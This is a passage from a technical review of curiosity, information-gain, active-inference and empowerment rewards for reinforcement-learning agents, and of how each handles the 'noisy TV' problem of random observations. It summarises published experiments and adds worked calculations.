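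The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After a 0, the next image was the same 0, and after a 1, it was a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor's error stayed much larger on the random transitions. The network with two outputs learned to predict a large variance there, and the two kinds of transition ended up equally rewarding.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents in a grid world of four or six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. This noisy TV greatly reduced how many places an ordinary prediction-error agent visited, and random network distillation also did badly. The aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected.

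It needed careful tuning, though. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, it found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With both set to 1, it found 85 without the television and 5 with it. The formula gives static an average reward of zero at these settings, so the agent should have been indifferent to the television. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the grid's sparse observations make the network less likely to predict noise. Their practice of setting negative rewards to zero may also have contributed. If rewards for static scatter evenly around zero, removing the negative ones makes the average positive. With $\lambda=0.1$, the network overestimates the noise tenfold, so the reward for nearly every frame of static is negative and gets set to zero.

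In Mario and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Agents learned only from intrinsic rewards. Without this action, random network distillation and inverse dynamics features did better than the aleatoric mapping agent, but with it they did worse. When random pixels replaced the photographs in Mario, only the aleatoric mapping agent avoided failing badly.

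They also found a naturally occurring noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent with inverse dynamics features kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. The earlier preprint by Mavor-Parker and colleagues adds that this agent scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so game scores can be a misleading measure of exploration. The same agent with noise subtraction did not fall into the trap.

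The predicted variance may not match the true noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that it may be least reliable in the unfamiliar places a curious agent should explore.

### Rewarding disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several forecasting models and reward the agent where their forecasts differ. The models start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their forecasts differ for situations that are rare in the data. As data accumulate, the forecasts converge, and on static they all become the same average grey.

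If each model in an ensemble predicts a random black-or-white pixel by averaging $N$ frames of its own, the variance of its forecast is $0.25/N$. After 100 frames the models' disagreement is about 0.0025, while the prediction error is still 0.25. The disagreement reward fades without the agent ever estimating the noise.

Pathak and colleagues report that the method worked in stochastic Atari games, in simulated physics and on a real robot, which learned to interact with objects without outside reward. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) applies the same idea in a *latent space*, the agent's learned, compressed code for its observations. Several models predict the next code, and the reward is the variance of their predictions.

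Independent tests of ensembles gave mixed results. In the grid world of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, an ensemble resisted the television, but in Mario it did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's estimate of what it has yet to learn breaks down when the trap holds many new states. One likely reason is that the models predict from the current image. When that image is a random pattern new to all of them, each has to extrapolate, and their predictions need not agree.

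### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward improvement in the forecasts. The difficulty is measuring improvement cheaply when every observation contains noise. The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which Hou and colleagues call *Learning Progress Monitoring*, uses two networks. One forecasts the next observation. The other, the *error model*, forecasts how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The agent then repeats four steps:

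1. Act, observe the result, and compute the logarithm of the current forecaster's mean squared error.
2. Store the transition for training the forecaster, and store the error in a queue of fixed length for training the error model.
3. Set the reward to the error that the error model expected from the previous forecaster, minus the error that the current forecaster just made. The reward is zero until the queue is full.
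4. After every $N$ steps in the environment, retrain both networks.

When a forecaster that predicts white for every random pixel learns to predict grey instead, its squared error halves and the agent receives a reward of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Later rewards from static average zero. On a learnable picture, every further halving of the error brings another 0.69, even when the error is already small.

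Hou and colleagues prove, for Gaussian noise and under some further assumptions, that this reward is at least a constant times the information gained about the forecaster's parameters, and that it is zero exactly when that gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which is a stronger claim, because the lower bound does not guarantee that a transition with more information gain earns a larger reward.

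They also prove that the error model has to forecast an average error. If the agent compares the current error with a single earlier one, the reward can be negative even though the agent has learned something. *Curiosity-Critic* reports a related failure in experiments, where a learning-progress agent that used a single sample as its baseline earned spurious rewards on noisy cells and could do worse than an agent that moved at random.

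Testing the updated forecaster on the frame it has just learned from also produces spurious reward. If each update moves the forecast 1% of the way towards the latest frame, the squared error on that frame falls by about 2%, whether or not the frame contains anything learnable. With a fixed learning rate, this reward never fades. Learning Progress Monitoring avoids the problem by computing each reward before the forecaster trains on that frame.

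#### Digits and a noisy maze

In the MNIST test described above, averaged over five runs, the reward from Learning Progress Monitoring fell to zero after about 150 training steps for both the repeated and the random digits. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the two kinds of transition differently, so it would have favoured the noise for a while. A third method, Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance (EDT), which rewards observations that seem many steps away from everything in the current episode, never stopped preferring the random digits.

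The maze was three-dimensional, with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. Agents saw colour images of 160 by 120 pixels and received no outside reward. Hou and colleagues ran three conditions with ten random seeds each. In the first, nothing was random. In the second, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In the third, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever the agent did nothing.

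Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy conditions, with 1,434 for the noisy wall and 1,340 for the random photographs. In the deterministic maze, it appears to have finished slightly behind EDT, which visited 1,276 places according to a figure caption. The text says that Learning Progress Monitoring led there too, but also gives its average over the three conditions as 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 for the deterministic maze. On average across all three conditions, it visited 95 more places than the second-best method. It also covered more of the maze with the noisy wall than without it.

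#### A car on a hill, and Atari

Hou and colleagues next tested the methods on MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley, with five seeds per method. They added a control that, when switched on, froze the car and gave the agent random readings. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached.

| Method | What earns reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
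|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Fall in forecast error | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | Distance in time from earlier observations | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | Distance between successive states | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | Error on a fixed random network | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | Error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
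| Inverse dynamics features | Error on features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to the noise, but four other methods explored more without noise. In the noisy version it led the ensemble by 6 points, but the reported spread of its own result was 14.6 points, so five seeds are too few to tell which is better. The aleatoric mapping agent did poorly even without noise, possibly because it is sensitive to $\lambda$ and $\eta$.

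The researchers added two idle actions to each of six Atari games. In the noisy versions, idling brought up a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six games. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in the original Space Invaders but lost its entire score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, without added noise, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million.

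### Why information gain fades slowly

Information gain about the parameters of the agent's model should also escape the trap, because a source of pure noise has only so much to teach. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove an identity that makes the comparison with prediction error exact. For an ideal learner,

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(o\mid h)]=I(o;\theta\mid h)+H(o\mid h,\theta)$$

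where $h$ is the agent's history and $\theta$ the unknown parameters. The left side is the expected surprise. As with the coin of unknown bias, the information gain on the right shrinks as the agent learns and the entropy of the noise does not. An agent rewarded for the information gain alone will eventually leave the television.

How soon it leaves depends on how many outcomes the television has. The following estimate is a standard statistical approximation applied to this case, not a result from these experiments. Suppose a source has $K$ possible outcomes with unknown probabilities $p_k$, and the agent has seen it $N$ times. Its estimate of each probability has a variance of about $p_k(1-p_k)/N$. The expected gain from one more observation is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the estimates, which for small errors is

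$$\frac12\sum_k\frac{p_k(1-p_k)/N}{p_k}=\frac{K-1}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

The expected information gain from a coin toss falls below 0.01 nats after about 50 tosses. Static with eight equally likely pictures takes about 350 frames to reach that level, and static with 256 pictures takes about 12,750. An agent that always chooses the largest expected gain will therefore watch the eight-picture static about seven times as often as it tosses the coin. The total gain from watching $N$ frames of static with $K$ pictures grows as $\tfrac12(K-1)\ln N$, which has no upper limit, although each frame adds less.

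The formula holds only when $N$ is much larger than $K$, and $K$ depends on the agent's model. Suppose a screen has 200 independent black-or-white pixels. If the agent learns a separate probability for each pixel, it has 200 unknown numbers to estimate, and the gain per frame is about $100/N$ nats, which falls below 0.01 after 10,000 frames. If the agent instead treats every pattern on the whole screen as a separate outcome, it has $2^{200}$ outcomes to learn about, and the gain will not fade in any practical time.

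Information gain depends less on the size of the noise than on the number of unknowns. If an outcome is a single number with Gaussian noise of known variance and an unknown mean, then after $N$ observations the next one gives about $1/(2N)$ nats of information about the mean, however large the variance is.

It also matters whether the agent's reward is the information gain it expected or the gain it got. Suppose an agent starts by considering every set of odds for eight pictures equally likely. After 100 frames of balanced static, another frame changes its beliefs by about 0.032 nats. After 100 views of a wall that always looks the same, another identical view changes them by only 0.0003 nats. But before that view, the agent should expect a gain of 0.027 nats, nearly as much as for static, because its model still allows a small chance of seeing one of the other seven pictures.

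Researchers seldom compute parameter information gain directly in image-based worlds. Hou and colleagues point out that this requires the agent to maintain a probability distribution over all its model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Ensembles and learning progress are approximations that take less computation, but they can make the agent sensitive to noise again.

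### The problem in 2026

Better training would not free every curious agent from the noisy-TV trap. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, calculated exactly which behaviour maximises each reward, leaving aside whether an agent could learn that behaviour. In their test world, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses whether to inspect the machine or keep a display that shows digits the agent chooses and random colours. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off the display. The agent knows the display's rules from the beginning, so it has nothing to learn from watching it.

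Every policy that maximises surprise skips the inspection, however much the agent values the future. An agent given a bonus for rarely seen observations also skips it if it acts for at least 64 steps. So does an agent that maximises empowerment, because the display responds to its choices. The total information gained about which world is real is a better objective. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent doesn't discount later gains, a policy that collects strictly more evidence always has a higher total.

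Elmoznino and colleagues tried to approximate information gain with an *in-context learner*, a sequence model that adapts its forecasts to its input history without retraining. They rewarded each observation according to how much it improved the model's forecasts of everything that followed. They proved that in general environments this reward also includes the information an observation carries about the next one, even when the agent already knows all the parameters.

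A television that jumps to a random channel when the agent presses a button, and then stays there, illustrates the problem. After each jump, the agent knows what the next frame will be if it leaves the remote alone. With eight channels, this information amounts to 2.08 nats, and the agent can gain it repeatedly by alternately pressing the button and waiting. Static that changes at every frame gives no reward, because no frame helps to predict the next. Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions equals information gain in every such environment. They obtain better results in settings where the outcome of an action does not depend on the current state, such as choosing a series of separate experiments.

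Some agents pass a noisy-TV test without handling noise explicitly. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that explores with a learned representation of how observations relate in time. The agent covered every state of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a region of noisy-TV states. Its coverage was compared only with the maximum possible, so the test does not show whether simpler methods would also have succeeded.

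*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper about agents built on language models, still lists the noisy TV as a well-known difficulty for curiosity. It describes rewarding a system for its own improvement, the principle behind learning-progress methods, as one of the defining features of computational curiosity.

Researchers have not yet settled what the agent should forecast. Ideally, its representation of observations would leave out the static and keep everything it might need to learn. In 2018, Burda and colleagues wanted a representation that was compact, kept all the important information and did not change during training, but none of the four they compared clearly had all three properties. Raw pixels keep everything, including the noise, while inverse dynamics features may drop important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Learning Progress Monitoring and most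 of the aleatoric mapping experiments forecast pixels directly, so they have to model the static in order to discount it. Finding a latent space that reliably leaves out noise in complex visual worlds remains an unsolved problem.

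## Simulations of active inference and of empowerment under controlled noise

Expected free energy and empowerment both give no value to static that is only sensor noise, so an agent that computed either one exactly would not need to learn to discount it. Designers can rarely compute these formulas exactly for camera images or moving robots, so they use learned or simplified estimates, which can respond to noise differently from the exact formulas. Most experiments with such agents contain some randomness but hold it fixed. Only the first experiment below ran the same agents with and without the noise.

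### Curiosity about a latent code

*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) compares two kinds of curiosity in simulated mazes. *Prediction-error curiosity* rewards the agent for errors in predicting the image. *Hidden state curiosity* rewards it for the distance between two beliefs about a compact latent code $z$, which its network forms at each step. The prior $p(z)$ uses only the agent's memory and its last action, and the posterior $q(z)$ also uses the new image. The reward is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\Vert p(z))$, limited to values between 0 and 1, and the paper derives it from the epistemic value in expected free energy.

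The agent was a duck in a physics simulator. It saw an 8-by-8 image with colour and distance, chose how far to turn and how fast to move, and had 30 steps to leave the maze. The exits differed in reward and in how hard they were to reach. In the noisy condition, walls near the worse exits changed colour at random at every step, so an agent drawn to the colours would be drawn away from the best exit. Tinker and colleagues trained 360 agents of each of six types in both conditions. The types were a baseline, one rewarded for varied actions, one with each of the two curiosities, and one combining each curiosity with the reward for varied actions.

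The changing walls hindered agents with prediction-error curiosity, but agents with hidden state curiosity were resilient to them. Agents explored most efficiently when they combined curiosity with varied actions.

This is transition noise, although the paper calls it observational, because the walls really change colour and the camera records them accurately. If the latent code recorded the colours, every change would be new information and the agent would receive a reward for watching, as it would with a television that jumps to random channels. But training discourages the network from recording them. The network is trained to predict the *next* image, with a penalty of 0.03 times the distance between posterior and prior. The current colours do not help predict the next ones, so recording them would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

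This protection is narrow because the penalty is small. Suppose a wall has two colours and repeats its last colour with probability $p$. For an ideal network, recording the colour adds a penalty of $0.03\,H(p)$ bits and improves the next forecast by $1-H(p)$ bits. By this calculation, recording is worthwhile once $p$ is above about 0.60. The agent would then gain almost a bit per step from a wall whose colour it could never reliably predict.

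Tinker and colleagues contrast their method with a 2019 experiment by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, who derived two information rewards from the same theory. *Parameter exploration* rewards an agent for resolving uncertainty about what rewards its actions bring, and *hidden state exploration* rewards it for actions that reveal an uncertain hidden state. Da Costa and colleagues call these novelty and salience, respectively. The agents were in a T-maze whose left arm gave a constant reward and whose right arm gave an uncertain one. They knew this layout in advance, which Tinker and colleagues consider a serious limitation, since a learning agent usually has to infer it.

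The two rewards can differ greatly when a payout is random. The parameter exploration reward for the right arm shrinks as the agent learns the arm's odds, as with the coin of unknown bias. If the designer also includes the payout of each visit in the hidden state, the hidden state exploration reward continues on every visit, and is one bit if the arm pays out half the time.

### The same distance with the opposite sign

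The distance between posterior and prior can also enter an objective the wrong way round. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) builds a deep active inference agent in stages to find out which parts work. One stage has an encoder that infers the hidden state from an image, a transition network that predicts the state from the previous state and action, and a critic that scores the actions. The researchers tested it on dSprites, a task with images of simple shapes and four actions, using five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of choosing actions. Only the models that maximised reward solved the task.

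A model that minimised expected free energy appeared to choose "down" every time. Champion and colleagues found evidence of this in its transition network, which was confident only about "down". This suggests that the model had gathered too little data on the other actions. The transition network of the reward-maximising model was much more certain of its predictions.

They trace the failure to the epistemic value, the only difference between the two models. As implemented, it favoured a *small* distance between the outputs of the encoder and the transition network. An agent can reduce that distance by repeating one action until it predicts the result very well. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while the other actions had negative average rewards.

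Hidden state curiosity and the formula for epistemic value both reward a large distance between the same two beliefs. Reversing the sign also reverses the response to noise. Among the three carts, an agent that minimised epistemic value would choose the one with the blurry sensor, because uninformative readings barely change its beliefs. It would also avoid actions that were uncertain only because it had too little data on them. Champion and colleagues varied the objective but not the noise, so the collapse does not show how their agent would have behaved in front of static. They conclude that the right form of epistemic value for deep agents remains an open question.

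Their review describes another way in which the noise in an agent's model can stop matching the noise in the world. Fountas and colleagues' 2020 agent divides the spread of its predicted next state by a number that falls when its habitual choice of action disagrees with its planned one, so its model of the world becomes noisier when it is undecided. In the cart example, doubling the modelled slip variance from 1 to 2 raises the epistemic value from 0.35 to 0.55 nats, even if the real wheels slip no more.

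### A robot and its sensor station

Kouw (2024), in *Planning to avoid ambiguous states through Gaussian approximations to non-linear sensors*, tested whether a robot would plan a path around places where it expects to lose track of its position. The robot starts at (0, −1) and has to reach (0, 1). A station at (0, 0) measures the robot's direction and distance, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each. A standard controller drives the robot straight over the station. The position estimate gets worse as the robot approaches, the controller's corrections become more drastic, and in Kouw's example the robot never reaches the target.

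The reading is a nonlinear function of position, so the agent has to approximate that function to keep its beliefs Gaussian. Whether the ambiguity varies from place to place depends on the approximation. Let a reading $o$ be $g(x)$ plus noise of variance $R$, and let the agent believe that the position $x$ has mean $m$ and variance $S$.

- The *first-order* approximation replaces the curve $g$ with its tangent at $m$. The sensor is then linear with fixed noise, so its ambiguity is the same everywhere.
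- The *second-order* approximation also includes the curvature $g''(m)$. The agent's Gaussian model can only represent a straight-line relation between position and reading, so it treats the curved part as extra noise:

$$\text{ambiguity}=\tfrac12\ln\Big(2\pi e\big(R+\tfrac12\,g''(m)^2S^2\big)\Big)$$

The ambiguity now rises where the sensor's curve bends sharply and where the agent is less certain of its position.

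Kouw ran 100 simulations of 30 steps with three agents. One used the first-order approximation, one the second-order approximation, and one the second-order approximation but scored only risk. All three went around the station. The full second-order agent made the widest detour, turning at a sideways distance of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the other two, and had the smoothest average path. The other two lost track of the robot in an unreported number of runs. The risk-only agent differs from the full second-order agent only in lacking the ambiguity term, so comparing the two isolates that term's effect.

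The first-order agent avoids the station because of risk. Close to the station, a small change in position causes a large change in direction, so the predicted readings spread out. With a position variance of 1 and a distance of 0.5, the first-order formula gives a direction variance of about 4, but the agent prefers 0.5.

The sensor noise in this experiment is the same everywhere, so by the exact definition the ambiguity is constant too. The station still measures position more precisely at close range, because an error of 0.001 in the direction corresponds to a smaller error in position. The following figures are calculated from Kouw's formulas for a robot that knows its position to within a standard deviation of 0.1.

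| Information gained from one reading (nats) | At distance 1 | At distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order approximation | 9.21 | 9.90 |
| Second-order approximation | 4.94 | 3.59 |

The exact values are almost equal to the first-order ones because the sensor noise is so small. The second-order approximation therefore reverses the ranking, and the agent avoids the place where an ideal observer would learn most. The "ambiguity" it avoids is mostly approximation error. The detour is still sensible for this robot, because it has to track its position with a Gaussian filter that fails near the station.

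The ambiguity can vary under the *unscented transform*, a method that passes a few test points through the sensor's curve and fits a Gaussian to the results. For example, if a sensor returns the cube of the state and the agent's belief has mean $m$ and variance 1, the usual three test points lead the agent to assign the sensor a noise variance of $R+18m^2$, which is $R$ at $m=0$ and $R+18$ at $m=1$. Kouw gives a proof that the ambiguity is constant, but it omits the terms that link each test point to its mirror image on the other side of the mean. An agent that uses the unscented transform may therefore also steer away from curved parts of its sensor, but Kouw did not simulate one.

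### Empowerment from two predictors

Jung and colleagues set the noise in their control tasks but did not compare results across noise levels. Their method needs explicit probabilities for each outcome and becomes too slow in large worlds, so researchers estimate empowerment there with neural networks instead.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to predict the agent's next view, one from the current view alone and the other from the current view and the action (*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*). The agent's reward is the first network's loss minus the second's, which should be large where knowing the action improves the prediction.

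They compared this agent with a curious agent and a baseline with no intrinsic reward. The curious agent's intrinsic reward was the loss of a network that compresses and then reconstructs the current view. This loss is high for unfamiliar views. All three agents were trained on small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal tile, that gave an outside reward only at the end. Each agent had ten training runs per task, and a run that never succeeded counted as 10 million steps.

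| Mean steps until first reliable success | Baseline | Curious agent | Empowerment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms in a row | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Locked door and key | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Corridor with a key and a ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The curious agent was significantly faster than the empowerment agent in the three rooms, and the empowerment agent was significantly faster in the corridor. With the locked door, the differences were significant only after the researchers removed one unusual run, and the curious agent was then faster than both others. They concluded that the two rewards helped about equally.

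The only reported randomness is in the layouts, which changed between episodes in the first two tasks. No episode contained anything like a noisy TV, although static should make the two agents behave differently. A network cannot compress random pixels, so the curious agent would keep earning a reward for watching them. The empowerment agent's two predictors would fail equally on static, so their losses would cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

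Even with that cancellation, the reward may not measure control. Each predictor's loss also includes a penalty for the information stored in its internal code, at full weight in the printed formula. Storing one bit about the action adds one bit to the penalty and improves the forecast by at most one bit. If the networks could represent any distribution, neither predictor would gain anything from storing information. Both would have the same minimum loss, and the reward would be zero no matter how much control the agent had. These networks are more limited because they predict each part of the view separately, so knowing the action can still reduce the loss. Massari and colleagues acknowledge that both agents rest on significant assumptions and approximations.

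They also reject a related estimator for use in exploration because its model of the channel from actions to sensors assumes the same level of noise everywhere. The estimator can detect where actions have strong effects, but it gives a precise actuator and an unreliable one the same score unless its learned encoding happens to rescale the readings to account for the difference in noise.

### Empowerment from learned skills

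Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, published in October 2026, took empowerment to much larger worlds. Their method, SEE, estimates the empowerment of a state from the number of distinguishable skills the agent can carry out there. Each skill is a complete policy that reacts to what the agent sees, so this is a form of closed-loop empowerment. The method repeats the following steps:

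1. One policy walks to a state that the current estimate rates as highly empowered.
2. The agent picks a random skill $z$ and follows it from there.
3. A classifier learns to identify the skill from the starting state and a later state.
4. The skills earn a reward for being identifiable, and the average value of the skills at a state becomes its estimated empowerment.
5. The first policy trains with this estimate as its reward.

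In one test, a four-legged simulated robot shared an arena with a ball. When all 42 of its state variables counted as outcomes, it learned to go to the centre of the arena, from which it could reach the most places. When only the ball's position counted, it went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In Craftax-Classic, a Minecraft-like survival game, the agent completed 7 to 8 of 22 achievements without outside reward. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* reported the best earlier result from intrinsic rewards alone, about 5.5 achievements. The agent gathered materials, made tools, avoided enemies and, early in training, built shelters.

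These worlds contain randomness, but Ji and colleagues never varied it to see how the agent would respond. The robot's starting position varied by up to a metre in each direction. They evaluated the agent in newly generated worlds of Craftax-Classic, a survival game with enemies in which the agent sees only part of the map. The paper does not describe slipping joints, faulty sensors or a source of static.

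In the continuous tasks, the researchers added Gaussian noise only to the states that the classifier saw in training, and the policies received clean states. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the four-legged robot and 0.01 for a gripper that moved blocks. Without it, the classifier could tell skills apart by tiny differences in the final state. Jung and colleagues added noise to their pendulum for the same reason. Craftax-Classic needed no added noise.

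The designer can also exclude noise by choosing which variables count toward the score. In Craftax-Classic, only the 12 features of the agent's inventory counted, so a flickering screen elsewhere in the world could not have raised the score directly. The restriction was meant to keep the agent from gaining empowerment by controlling its own hunger or health, for example with a skill that made its health fall.

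#### How the estimate could misread a noisy world

In theory, the classifier's average score is a lower bound on closed-loop empowerment even when the environment is random. When a skill's outcome is unreliable, the classifier identifies the skill less often and the estimate falls. Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between training the classifier and improving the skills raises this bound. The proof requires a perfect classifier, however, and they state that its assumptions do not hold with neural networks.

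In the continuous tasks, the agent relabels its past experience, a shortcut that could change its response to noise. After a sequence of actions, the method replaces the skill the agent was following with the one that best fits what happened. Ji and colleagues report that this introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into one another, but they keep it because it helps the method scale.

In a random world, relabelling could also make an agent overestimate its control by treating lucky outcomes as the result of its skills. Suppose the agent has two skills, "kick left" and "kick right", and the ball goes the intended way 70% of the time. The outcome then carries 0.12 bits of information about the skill. The classifier gives 0.49 bits to a kick that matches its skill and −0.74 to one that does not, which averages 0.12. If the agent relabels each kick with the direction the ball went, its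 data contain only matches, and it estimates its control at 0.49 bits, about four times the true value. The experiments do not show how large this error would be in practice, because their continuous tasks had no such random kicks.

The other shortcut concerns the reward for the skills. The classifier computes a match score $f$ between a skill and the change it produced, and the correct reward subtracts a normalising term:

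$$r=f(z)-\lambda\,\ln\big(\text{average of }e^{f}\text{ over all skills}\big)$$

With $\lambda=1$, this estimates the information that the outcome carries about the skill, and with $\lambda=0$ it is only the match score. Ji and colleagues start at 0 because the normalising term discourages exploration, and they raise $\lambda$ to 1 during training.

The normalising term also determines how a random disturbance affects the reward. In the task with the four-legged robot, a skill is a direction in a plane, and the match score $f$ is ten times the agent's movement in that direction, measured in a learned representation. If a disturbance moves the state by 0.5 in a random direction, regardless of the skill, the match score averages zero, because the movement is as likely to be against the chosen direction as along it. The normalising term is about 3.30 nats, so the correct reward penalises the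 disturbance heavily until training removes it from the representation. The early reward does not penalise it on average.

In Craftax-Classic, the agents that kept $\lambda$ at 0 throughout did best, with more than 9 achievements, while those that kept it at 1 throughout earned far fewer. But with $\lambda$ at 0, the reward was furthest from the formula and no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment.

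Conversely, a more flexible classifier gave the four-legged robot higher empowerment estimates, yet the robot covered less ground and did not settle in the centre of the arena. With the ball, the same classifier led to visits to 280 of 576 cells, compared with 539 for the standard version. Another variant, which followed the definition of empowerment more closely by conditioning on the exact starting state, learned to distinguish skills by small perturbations and barely moved the robot. Ji and colleagues therefore judge their agents by separate measures, such as the distance to the ball. Anyone who adds noise to these worlds would have to do the same, since a falling estimate could mean that the agent had lost control or only that the classifier had become worse at detecting control.

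## Experiments that run the rival objectives in the same noisy world

Most of the experiments above tested one family of objective at a time, so a difference between a curious agent in one study and an empowerment agent in another could come from the task or the noise as easily as from the objective. Two studies each test different families in a single noisy world. One world has a slippery floor, and the other has an unreliable food supply.

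### Lava, walls and ice

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses a world built with MiniGrid, a toolkit for simple grid games. The agent starts in the upper right corner and has to leave through a gap between walls and lava. It can reach the larger area beyond the gap by a shortcut across ice or by a longer, reliable route. It can step forward, turn left or turn right. Lava kills it and ends the episode. Its moves on ice have random results, which is a form of actuator noise.

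Their first agent is *tabular*. It knows its position and heading exactly, and it counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. It plans with these counts to collect one of the following rewards:

- *Novelty* is minus the logarithm of the share of its time that the agent has spent in the state.
- *Information gain* is the amount by which the agent expects its forecast of an action's result to change if it tries the action once more.
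- *Empowerment* here looks one action ahead, and the researchers computed it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.
- Two combined rewards add or multiply information gain and empowerment.

Each agent ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often slid from the ice into lava while learning how the ice behaved. The empowerment agent never left its starting state and never died. The agent that added the two rewards explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned how it behaved, and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. That ratio is undefined for the empowerment agent because it had no deaths.

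The empowerment agent's behaviour follows from its initial model, which treats every next state as equally likely after every action. The estimated empowerment of a state is therefore zero before the agent has tried anything there. Once it has tried all three actions in a state with a solid floor, the model assigns about 99% probability to the result it saw for each action, and the estimate rises almost to the maximum of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. A wall doesn't lower this, because bumping into it still has a different result from turning. The agent's starting state therefore soon scores nearly the maximum, while the states around it score zero until the agent visits them.

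Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain failed to recognise the ice as randomness that experience cannot reduce. Their formula suggests a milder reading. For an action with $K$ equally likely results that the agent has tried $N$ times, the expected change in the forecast is approximately

$$\frac{K-1}{2(N+1)^2}\ \text{nats}$$

which fades even faster than information about the odds themselves. A slippery step with four possible results is worth about 0.012 nats after ten tries and 0.00015 after a hundred. The agent may simply not have had time to get bored. The paper's text gives no grid size, but 100 open cells with four headings and three actions would mean 1,200 sets of odds to learn, and 10,000 steps allow about eight tries of each. On this reading the deaths were the price of learning real odds next to lava, and longer runs would show whether the visits to the ice stop.

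The same arithmetic explains why simply adding the rewards worked. In a world with 400 states, trying an action for the first time changes the forecast by about 5.9 nats, from all states being equally likely to 99% on one state. Empowerment is worth at most 1.1 nats per step. The agent therefore explores first, then behaves like an empowerment agent and prefers firm ground as the information runs out. This order depends on the relative size of the two rewards, which nobody tuned, so it could change in a world with many more actions.

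### When the agent learns its own states

Mantiuk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a compressed code of its observations and plans with it. The agent received a partial view of the grid as pixels and ran for a million steps. With empowerment alone, it explored the whole starting corner but still did not get through the gap. Adding or multiplying the rewards helped it less than it had helped the tabular agent.

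They also used four kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either stochastic or deterministic. Harmful worlds contained lava or balls that reduced the agent's reward. In stochastic worlds, walls or balls that blocked the way changed position at random. The agent first trained on an intrinsic reward alone. It then tackled new layouts with only an outside reward, which measured how useful the earlier exploration had been.

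Novelty and information gain did best in the deterministic worlds, and empowerment did better in the stochastic ones. The combined rewards generally equalled or beat each single reward. In deterministic worlds, the empowerment agent settled in what the researchers call a "comfort zone" far from obstacles. In stochastic worlds, it could not keep its options open by standing still, because a wall might move in front of it, so it kept roaming. The information-gain agent had the most trouble in the stochastic, harmless world. Its observations varied a great deal, but it very rarely reached the goal because it stayed near its starting area and watched the walls move. The novelty agent could gain reward easily because a few dimensions of its own code changed at every step, even when little had happened.

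Mantiuk and colleagues describe the information-gain result as contrary to what one might expect from theory, but their two agents had different rewards. The tabular agent's reward concerns the odds of each transition. The DreamerV3 agent's reward is what Tinker and colleagues called hidden state curiosity, and theory predicts that it never fades if the code records where a randomly moving wall went. A wall that blocks the way is harder to leave out of the code than the changing colours in Tinker's maze.

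The DreamerV3 agent computes empowerment for randomly chosen actions instead of the best mixture, which also affects the combined reward. If the agent's model is perfect and each image determines the code exactly, the two rewards add up on average to the whole entropy of the next code, by the same identity that split the cart's readings into information from the command and information from the slip. The sum therefore rewards variety from any cause, which could be why the combination helped this agent less. The product avoids this problem because it is zero wherever the agent has no influence. The real networks only approximate these quantities, and the reported results don't distinguish the sum from the product well enough to test this explanation.

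### Information gain without preferences

None of these agents minimises expected free energy. The information-gain agent has no preferred outcomes, so the only thing it loses by entering lava is the information it could have collected later in the episode. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how an active inference agent would behave on the ice.

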